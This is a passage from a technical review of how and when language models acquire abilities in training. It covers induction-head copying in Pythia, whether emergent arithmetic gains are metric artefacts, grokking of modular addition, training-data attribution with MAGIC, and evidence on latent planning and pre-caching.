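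All ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at quite different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Results were similar on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared before, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the abruptness.

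To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded one head's attention pattern. They then ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing only that head's pattern with the recorded one. They did this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the swap raised the probability of the right answer. Swapping in the patterns of up to 16 top heads together recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints. In the copying task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, as the standard account predicts.

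The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right information once its attention went to the right place, which is good evidence that attention was the last thing missing. The size of the recovery is less impressive than it looks, though, because the heads were chosen by their effect on the same prompt used to measure it. The experiment also doesn't explain why one seed reached this point long before another.

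Part of the answer may be that useful attention patterns are hard to find. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell's colour depends on a few neighbouring cells in the row above. With 512 cells per row, a model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the relevant cells, it learned almost at once. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that in a simplified setting the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that training searches for a useful pattern in each head independently, so a model with more heads has more chances of finding one. That would explain why larger models tend to learn sooner. Adding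 heads did help in their artificial tasks, but they haven't tested the explanation in Pythia.

Differences between seeds also affect claims about emergence with model size, not just during training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the scores clustered around two peaks, one for runs that mostly succeeded and one for runs that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the proportion of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped. Someone who trained one model at each size might see a sudden leap or a smooth rise, depending on the seed.

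The two peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They also appeared in small models that learned to turn statements into questions. Of 80 six-layer models, most applied the correct grammatical rule every time and some never did. A third experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights. The researchers randomised its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and retrained each version. Scores on a multiple-choice test again fell into two groups, one of which had failed to learn the answer format. This third experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining, because all 80 versions inherited most of their weights from the same run.

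The question "When does a Pythia model with 70 million weights learn to copy?" is therefore incomplete. For a given model size, the answer is a range of points in training, together with the proportion of runs that never learn to copy.

### Tracing an induction head to its training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to find out which training text produces an induction head. They used an influence function to score training examples by their estimated effect on one head's behaviour, instead of on the loss on a test question. They measured that behaviour by how strongly the head promotes the right token on artificial repeated sequences, and limited the calculation to the head's weights. For the smallest Pythia model, they scored all 1,024,000 text samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, when the head formed.

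They then tested these scores by retraining Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million weights. Removing roughly the top tenth of samples slowed the formation of the head, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same to an equal number of random samples had almost no effect. The most influential samples were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, code, database rows, and repeated strings of gibberish. Repeated phrases explained only part of the effect, because control samples matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens had a weaker effect.

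The choice of data affected how quickly the head formed much more than how strong it became. Models with samples removed and models with samples duplicated ended up with similar scores. Influential samples were spread evenly through training, and samples from earlier or later periods also worked when Chen and colleagues moved them into the critical period. The head continued to develop even when they ignored a random 95% of the samples in that period.

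These models did not learn to copy from any particular document. Howe's networks, by contrast, never learned to copy when their training data had no repetition. Ordinary text seems to contain far more repetition than a model needs, which would explain both results. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models on the dataset used for Pythia and found that 31.7% of tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the same stretch of text.

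Chen and colleagues also had a language model describe the patterns in the influential samples and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this artificial text during training raised induction scores by 10% to 16% at four model sizes. Text based on the 14-million-weight model's samples helped the 160-million-weight model more than text based on the larger model's own samples, so what makes a sample useful for learning to copy is evidently not specific to one model.

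### The ability outlasts the heads

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three larger models through training: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights but uses only about a billion of them for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the token to be copied at least 50 times as much attention as it gave a typical other position. By this standard, Pythia had at least three induction heads by the 6-billion-token checkpoint, OLMo by 23 billion, and OLMoE by 20 billion. OLMoE could have had them earlier, since 20 billion tokens is its first public checkpoint. All three checkpoints fall within about the first 2% of training.

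Some attention patterns develop much later than induction. Many heads in trained models become attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token, whatever the text contains. At least half of OLMo's heads had become sinks by 264 billion tokens, and at least half of OLMoE's by 419 billion. In each model, that is more than ten times the number of tokens at which induction appeared.

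The heads responsible for induction also changed during training. Xu compared the induction heads present when the ability first appeared with those present at the end. Of all the heads in either group, only about a third were in both. OLMoE's two strongest early heads initially gave the right token 165 and 156 times the baseline attention, but by the end they gave it only about 3 times and 1 times the baseline.

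Xu disabled the former induction heads in the finished models to see whether they still mattered. In Pythia, they had become attention sinks, and disabling them no longer reduced copying. In OLMoE, one had switched to attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token, and disabling it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Another OLMoE head had attended to earlier occurrences throughout training and never met the criterion for an induction head. Disabling it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

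A search for heads with the standard induction pattern therefore misses some that contribute to copying. The date at which copying arises also depends on whether it is defined as the behaviour, which appears early, or as the set of heads that does it in the finished model, which is complete only much later. Each of Xu's models comes from a single run, so another seed would probably change which heads drop out.

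### What one prompt leaves out

Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt for each task because the date of emergence varied between prompts, which made trends harder to measure. Using a single prompt is a sensible way to isolate a sudden change, but the date then depends on the prompt as well as the model.

The researchers checked how much the prompt mattered in the 410-million-weight models by finding the 16 most important heads for different copying prompts. On average, two prompts shared about six of these heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The overlap ranged from ten heads in one run to two in another. The researchers suggest that a model may learn how to copy and when to copy at different times.

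This comparison covers only seven of the ten runs because it excludes any run that didn't copy correctly on every prompt. All ten had passed the original test, so requiring success on every prompt would apparently reduce the number of runs counted as having the capability from ten to seven, without any change to the models.

A model might also get the right answer by counting instead of copying. Baherwani and colleagues abbreviate the prompt as "1 ... 9 1 ... 8", with 9 as the right answer. If the dots stand for the numbers in between, 9 is also the next number in the count. Harding and Sharadin's test for coincidental success would settle this by replacing the first 9 with another number and checking whether the prediction changes to match. The attention patterns are evidence that these models do copy, but a test of behaviour shouldn't have to depend on them.

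Testing the final checkpoint first creates a different problem, because a run that learned to copy and later forgot would count as one that never learned. Howe found a Pythia model that partly lost the ability.

The amount of repetition in the prompt matters even more. Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-weight model with Pythia's settings and gave it 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again. After only 5,000 training steps, it supplied the missing 25th token 93.7% of the time. Xu placed a single pair of tokens in a long random sequence and repeated only the first of the pair. The finished models produced the second token about 4% or 5% of the time. Both tests fit the definition of induction, yet a model of this size appears to copy almost perfectly on the first and hardly at all on the second.

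This is probably because one repeated token is only weak evidence that the whole sequence is repeating, while 24 are strong evidence. A model may therefore be able to copy in Xu's test but usually predict something else, which Harding and Sharadin would describe as not trying. A better definition would specify how many tokens repeat and how far apart the copies are, and would report the success rate as these vary. Larger models may well still learn sooner under this definition, but the individual dates would probably change.

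### Copying and "in-context learning"

Researchers often describe induction heads as the source of in-context learning, a term with two common meanings. One is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy because the word isn't in the prompt. The other is that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more preceding text to use. Researchers usually measure this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th.

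Olsson and colleagues set out both meanings and chose the loss-based one. The difference in loss grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) as induction heads formed, and disabling those heads in small models made the difference much smaller. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but said that their evidence there was mainly correlational. They pointed out that a more basic change, such as learning to combine the work of different layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

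*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested both meanings in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding this encoding to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that some heads important for few-shot tasks showed no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

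Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads that weren't also among the top function-vector heads reduced it little more than disabling random heads did. Induction heads mattered more on the loss-based measure, at least in models with more than 345 million weights. Earlier studies had found that disabling induction heads harmed few-shot learning, but Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of that harm to heads that acted as both induction and function-vector heads.

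In Pythia, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as strong induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the other direction. They speculated that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Şahin and colleagues tested whether models need that intermediate step. They trained a billion-weight model from scratch and left out of the loss every token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. At the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had made almost no difference at step 5,000.

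The model still learned few-shot tasks that require it to produce an answer rather than copy one. Across 34 of them it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, it scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model, and the ability appeared at a similar point in training. The experiment shows that few-shot learning doesn't depend on the usual sudden growth of copying, but it doesn't show that few-shot learning could arise without any induction heads, since the model still developed some weak ones.

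On the loss-based measure, however, the same model got worse during training, so it was losing in-context learning in one sense of the term while having it in the other. Chen and colleagues report that changing the training data altered both induction heads and in-context learning, and they present this as causal evidence of a link between the two. But they used the loss-based measure, which mostly reflects copying, so their result doesn't show that induction heads cause few-shot learning.

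## Multi-step arithmetic

The copying tests required a single token, but the answer to an arithmetic problem usually has several digits. Benchmarks usually mark the whole answer right or wrong, so an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as an answer with five. This scoring rule strongly affects when models seem to learn arithmetic.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. This definition compares models of different sizes, not one model at different points in training. Arithmetic is one of the paper's main examples. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until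 they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Adding four- or five-digit numbers required the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion.

Wei and colleagues warned that exact-match scoring might make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. They checked six tasks that showed jumps and found that the loss on the correct answers had been improving even in models that scored near chance. But they doubted that scoring explained everything, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer that one wrong digit would make incorrect.

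In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this warning into a mathematical model. Suppose the probability p of getting each digit right rises smoothly as models grow. If errors on different digits are independent, then for an answer of L digits

P(whole answer right) = pᴸ

expected number of wrong digits = L(1 − p)

For five-digit answers, this gives:

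| Probability of each digit being right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model goes from getting almost every answer wrong to getting most right. The number of wrong digits falls linearly over the same range.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with p = 0.2 gets a whole five-digit answer right about once in 3,000 problems, which is 32 times as often as a model that guesses digits at random. But both would probably score zero on a test of a few hundred problems.

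Suppose a researcher says a model has learned to add at the first checkpoint where it gets half its answers right. By the same arithmetic, this requires a per-digit accuracy p of 0.79 for three-digit answers, 0.87 for five digits, and 0.93 for ten. If p rises smoothly during training, the researcher will therefore get three different dates for the same model, depending on the length of the answers in the test.

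Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. They gave the models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems and scored each answer both by exact match and by the number of edits needed to correct it. On the longer answers, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size, whereas the number of edits fell steadily. When they added more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

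They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that people had labelled emergent. One was exact match. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, which they say explains why jumps also appear on classification tasks. When they rescored LaMDA on such tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also created a jump deliberately, using an image classifier whose accuracy rose smoothly with size. It seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they counted a success only if it classified several images in a row correctly.

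Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A missed carry, for example, can spoil several digits at once. Counting wrong digits isn't a neutral measure of arithmetic either. If the right answer is 5,000, then 4,999 has four wrong digits and 9,000 has only one. Exact match is the better measure for anyone who wants to use a model as a calculator, even if it jumps, because they need the whole answer to be right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in exact-match accuracy isn't by itself evidence of a jump in anything else.

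### Gains that stay abrupt under smooth measures

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps were artefacts, and said that language models might still have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

One objection is that the score Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify which BIG-Bench metrics showed jumps can miss a large jump. The score divides the total change across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the last step is 70 points. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic,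 on which it finds discontinuities that the choice of metric doesn't explain.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offered a more direct test. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of text and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were two sets of exam questions and a set of mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the size of the model. The threshold was still there when they rescored the exams by the probability of the right option or by the Brier score. (The Brier score did improve somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that it can do so without the model getting better at the task.)

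They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition covers both larger models and later checkpoints, since both usually have a lower loss. But they applied the continuous measures only to the exams and scored the word problems by exact match, so they didn't answer Schaeffer and colleagues' objection for arithmetic.

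Zhao and colleagues' addition runs still split into two groups on one continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. A single poorly predicted digit is enough for a bad score, but the measure has no threshold that could create a gap between the groups.

Smooth measures can mislead too, by averaging away abrupt changes. If a model learns a hundred skills suddenly but at different times, its average loss falls smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes in a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. They tracked the loss on each example and grouped examples with similarly shaped loss curves. The groups corresponded to digit positions, such as units or tens. Carrying didn't form its own group, because the loss on a digit that requires a carry also depends on other skills.

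To separate the skills, they divided each change in loss according to the direction in which the weights had moved. If one update takes the weights from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, the change in the loss on example x due to movement along direction b is roughly

⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The first factor is how fast the loss on x changes along b, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction. They added a correction for curvature and chose directions in which the loss curves steeply. When they grouped examples by how their loss changed along each direction, they recovered carrying as well as the digit positions. Asking when this model learned to add could therefore give one point in training for a digit position and another for carrying, neither of them visible in the overall loss.

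We can expect some abrupt changes inside a network because parts of a mechanism may be of little use until the last part is in place, as with the attention patterns that completed copying. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, changed suddenly at the same point in training, which would be unlikely if each change were an artefact of its own metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears with a different metric, prompt and subset of the data, and whether a change in mechanism accompanies it. The last check is impossible for most arithmetic benchmarks because nobody knows how the model does the sums, but it is possible for modular addition.

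### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 makes 17. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Training included weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. As usual in grokking, the network soon got all its training pairs right, but it took about 10,000 passes through them (epochs) to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the test pairs.

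Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It treats numbers as rotations around a circle, so sums wrap around at 113, where they complete a full turn.

1. The network turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k, which they call the key frequencies.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
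3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos w(a + b − c) and adds up the results for the five frequencies. At the right answer every cosine equals 1, its maximum. At wrong answers the five waves are out of step, so their sum is lower.

They checked this account by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

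Once researchers knew the algorithm, they could use two losses to measure how much of it was present at each point in training. Restricted loss is the loss on the task when only the key frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the algorithm becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm rather than memorised answers.

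For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised the training data, and neither excluded loss nor restricted loss showed any sign of the algorithm. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

This complicates both sides of the dispute about metrics. Test loss is a continuous measure and it still fell abruptly, so the jump wasn't an artefact of exact match. Yet the mechanism behind it had been growing gradually since around epoch 1,400, while the behaviour appeared only around epoch 10,000. The length of this delay depends on the training setup as well as the task. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together, and without weight decay or similar regularisation, the network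 never generalised.

These progress measures have limits. Restricted loss depends on the five frequencies that the network ended up using, so nobody could have computed it during the run. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come. The measures don't carry over easily to other operations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, describes the Fourier account as specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a measure of how few frequencies dominate tracks progress on addition, but that multiplication needs a different measure, based on whether the network's weights favour sines or cosines. The modular addition networks are also tiny and trained only on sums, so their circular algorithm is not evidence about how GPT-3 adds.

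### Tracing arithmetic to training data

In modular addition, every training example is a sum. A language model learns arithmetic from text of many kinds, so one can also ask which kind taught it. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, studied this with models of 86 million and 152 million weights, which they trained from scratch so that they knew everything the models had read. The main run, with the larger model, used 3 billion tokens, half of them web text and half artificial arithmetic in four families:

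- worked examples, which state a problem in a fixed layout and then write out each step;
- primitive facts, which are single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176;
- verbal procedures, such as "Start with 17. Multiply by 2 to get 34. Add 6 to get 40.";
- code traces, which do the same with lines of program code.

Each family had the same number of tokens and the same amount of repetition. The training problems had one or two steps, in every order except addition followed by multiplication. Lee and colleagues reserved that order for the test of 200 problems, such as "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3". To solve a problem, a model had to write every number in the solution correctly. Models trained without the arithmetic solved none of the 200, and a search of the web text used in one of the training mixtures found no copies of the test problems.

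The main model solved none of the 200 problems at step 1,510, 17 at step 2,114, 89 at step 2,718 and 174 at step 4,530. It had solved all of them by about a third of the way through its 91,553 steps. Exact match again makes the gain look sudden because it doesn't measure earlier progress. Lee and colleagues tracked the loss on eight held-out problems over a short stretch of training from each of these checkpoints. The median loss was 0.342 over the stretch that began with no problems solved, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.71 for each token of the solution. It was 0.101, or about 0.90 per token, over the stretch that began with 17 solved. The model was already getting much of each solution right, including the layout, when its score was still zero.

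#### MAGIC and the linear datamodeling score

Lee and colleagues used an attribution method called MAGIC. Unlike the classic influence function, it doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. Suppose a stretch of training uses n blocks of text, and multiply the loss on block i by a number wᵢ, which is normally 1. With the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, the loss on a test problem at the end depends only on these numbers, so call it f(w). MAGIC works backwards through every update to compute

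βᵢ = ∂f/∂wᵢ

This is the block's score. Removing a set of blocks R means setting their wᵢ to 0, so the predicted effect of removal on the test loss is

f(without R) − f(all blocks) ≈ −Σ βᵢ, summed over the blocks in R

A positive score means a block is harmful, because removing it should lower the loss. The derivative is exact, but it only describes the effect of very small changes. Removing a block is not a small change, so retraining is still the only real check.

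The linear datamodeling score (LDS) summarises that check. For each of their four main stretches of training, Lee and colleagues did the following:

1. They removed a random 1% of the blocks and added up the scores of those blocks to predict the change in loss.
2. They went back to the same checkpoint, trained without the blocks and measured the actual change.
3. They repeated this 48 times with different random sets.
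4. They ranked the 48 predictions and the 48 measured changes, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

An LDS of 1 means the predictions put the removals in the right order, and 0 means they were no better than chance. Because the LDS uses only the order, it would still be 1 if every prediction were ten times too large. It also tests predictions about small random removals, so a high value doesn't show that the scores can predict what happens when an entire family is removed.

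#### Short windows succeed where the full run fails

Attribution over a full run of the 86-million-weight model failed. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which would multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. When Lee and colleagues capped the quantity, every score was finite, but the LDS was 0.22 on one seed and 0.17 on another. With 12 retrainings per seed, neither value was distinguishable from chance.

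Short windows worked much better. In the main run of the larger model, the median LDS for 100-step windows was 0.99 before the skill appeared, 0.86 as it appeared, and 0.99 both as it formed and once it was established. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since 25-step windows on the smaller model reached 0.97 to 0.99. In one series on the smaller model, the LDS fell as the windows got longer, from between 0.57 and 0.94 at 100 steps to 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400. Following the updates matters too, since a method that needs less compute and compares gradients at a single checkpoint scored between −0.08 and 0.21. Its rankings still looked plausible, with arithmetic among the helpful text and web pages among the harmful.

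So the scores can be trusted for 100 steps of a run of more than 90,000, and over those steps they explain a fall in loss. Accuracy hardly moved within the windows that Lee and colleagues checked. The largest change was from 1 problem solved to 8, and no window contains the whole rise from 0 to 200.

Attribution within a window of training also misses the effect of anything the model was trained on before the window began. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on web text and another on code, neither containing any arithmetic, and then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on web text solved 26 of the 200 problems, and the one pretrained on code solved 130. Something in the code had prepared the model to learn arithmetic, and attribution within the arithmetic phase would miss it. With only one model of each kind, though, some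 of the gap could be due to chance.

#### Families of text, not single blocks

A block that helped in one run was about as likely as any other to help in the next. When Lee and colleagues trained on identical blocks but changed the batch size, the optimiser or its settings, the correlation between the two runs' rankings of the blocks by score was between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better. It would therefore be a mistake to say that a particular document taught models to do arithmetic.

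Patterns across families did carry over. As the skill appeared, worked examples and primitive facts took up 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of the most helpful 5% of blocks, and about as much of the most harmful 5%. Blocks from these families moved the test loss a lot in both directions, and each family's average score was close to zero. The pattern shows which text the model was sensitive to at that moment, but it doesn't show that this text was necessary for learning the skill.

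Lee and colleagues tested which training data mattered by removing whole families of blocks. Starting from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, they took out 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight epochs. They ran each condition three times.

| Text removed | Problems solved, out of 200 | Arithmetic in the remaining text |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | 42.9% |
| Primitive facts | 126 | 42.9% |
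| Code traces | 139 | 42.9% |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 | 42.9% |
| Random blocks | 148 | 50.0% |
| Web text (a quarter of it) | 163 | 57.1% |

Without worked examples, the models solved no problems in any of the three runs, compared with 148 after random deletion. The four arithmetic families rank in the same order as their shares of the most helpful blocks, though this would happen by chance one time in 24.

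The last column matters for interpreting the smaller differences. Lee and colleagues warn that removing web text raised the proportion of arithmetic, which may explain why those models did better. Removing any of the arithmetic families left less arithmetic than random deletion did, which may have made those models do worse. It is therefore fairer to compare removing primitive facts with removing code traces or verbal procedures than with random deletion. The loss from removing primitive facts is then about 13 to 18 problems instead of 22.

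#### Arithmetic or format?

The result for worked examples is far too large for the proportion of arithmetic to explain, but Lee and colleagues point out that worked examples are also the only family in the same format as the test. Removing them took away every example of how to lay out an answer, as well as some practice in chaining operations. The models could still practise chaining operations on verbal procedures and code traces. They also ended up solving fewer than the 17 problems they could solve at the start, as one would expect if they had lost the habit of answering in the test's format.

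Other results show how much these models' accuracy depends on format. When Lee and colleagues posed a set of benchmark problems in seven formats, models trained on arithmetic got up to 99% right in numerical notation or as verbal procedures, but at most 2% right in ordinary English. If the format asked for just the answer, they scored zero because they wrote out a worked solution anyway. They also almost always failed at single additions and subtractions when the number to add or subtract had three digits, since those in training had at most two.

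Format can mislead attribution methods as well. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When they added documents that copied the format of the test questions but concerned something else, TRAK, a well-known attribution method, found almost none of the right documents. This was an error, since the added documents didn't contain the answers. Lee and colleagues' scores are not wrong in this way, because retraining confirmed them. Worked examples do affect the test loss, but that loss measures both the arithmetic and the format.

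Primitive facts are better evidence about the arithmetic itself. They differ in format from the test and contain no chained operations, yet removing them hurt performance more than removing code traces or verbal procedures. Practice with single operations apparently helped in a way that matching the test's format can't explain, although the effect is modest and based on three runs.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that a change to the training data can have the predicted effect without confirming the explanation that motivated it. They recommend testing models in formats that played no part in the attribution. An experimenter could do this by rewriting the 200 held-out problems as verbal procedures and giving them to the models that trained without worked examples. If those models solved them, worked examples had mainly taught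 the test's format. If they failed, worked examples had probably taught something about combining operations that the other families had not.

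## Planning ahead while writing a sentence

Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, yet some sentences seem to need preparation. A poet who wants to end a line with "rabbit" usually has to introduce something related to rabbits earlier in the line. A model might choose its rhyme early and write towards it, or look for one only when the line is nearly over. Both methods can produce the same line, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one it used.

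Researchers use the term "latent planning" for planning that a model does in its internal activations without writing the plan out. Searching for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal, as in a puzzle, is a different ability. Some researchers credit a model with planning if they can predict its later words from its current activations. Others require that something in the activations cause both those later words and the words leading up to them. Far fewer models meet the causal definition.

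### Predicting later words from activations

At each position in a text, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a single hidden state reveals about tokens beyond the next one. In GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, a single hidden state at some layers was enough to predict the model's later tokens with more than 48% accuracy.

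Other researchers looked for information about text further ahead. Pochinkov tried to decode the topic of a new paragraph from models' activations just before they started writing it. Dong and colleagues had models write stories and trained probes (small separate networks) to predict features of each story from the activations at the end of the prompt. Pal and colleagues didn't describe their result as planning, but these researchers did.

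Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model isn't necessarily planning ahead just because a probe can predict its later output. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but the model only has to add 2 each time and doesn't need to represent 12 while it is writing 4. Probes can also pick up information that a model contains but never uses.

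Hanna and Ameisen tested this on a task like Dong and colleagues', giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, the other prompt's animal should usually have appeared. It appeared less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the original animal didn't change.

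The model can still read the story's opening after the swap, so it may choose an animal that suits the opening only when it reaches that word. The words before the animal don't suggest a plan either. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but that description would fit many other animals.

### Storing something for later

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why hidden states contain information about later tokens. One possibility is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token because it will be useful later. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later tokens too.

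Training can produce pre-caching because later positions draw on earlier ones through attention. A model uses the same weights at every position, but suppose we count each use separately and write θᵢ for the weights as used at position i. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the gradient is

Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all positions i and j with i ≤ j

The terms with i = j train the model to predict the next token, and the terms with i < j train it to compute things at position i that reduce the loss at the later position j. Wu and colleagues trained models without the i < j terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the models became.

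The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. A two-layer model reads a stream of random numbers and occasionally has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add the results. It can't easily compute the function ten times at once, but it can compute it once at each position and store the result. Models with ordinary training did this even when the sum was needed only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the stored values were never used. Myopic models did little better than a model that always outputs zero.

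The results were different on English text. A 124-million-weight GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, myopic training increased the loss more in larger models, so larger models seem to do more pre-caching. However, Wu and colleagues started these runs from fully pretrained models, and disrupting what they had already learned may account for some of the increase.

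Pre-caching and planning are different. The copying mechanism can involve pre-caching, since a previous-token head stores a record at each position that an induction head may use much later, but copying a repeated name requires no plan. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found that myopic models couldn't learn a toy task with a similar two-step mechanism. Planning also need not involve pre-caching. A model about to write "an accountant" must already represent "accountant" to choose "an", so the plan helps predict the next token.

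### Rabbits and habits

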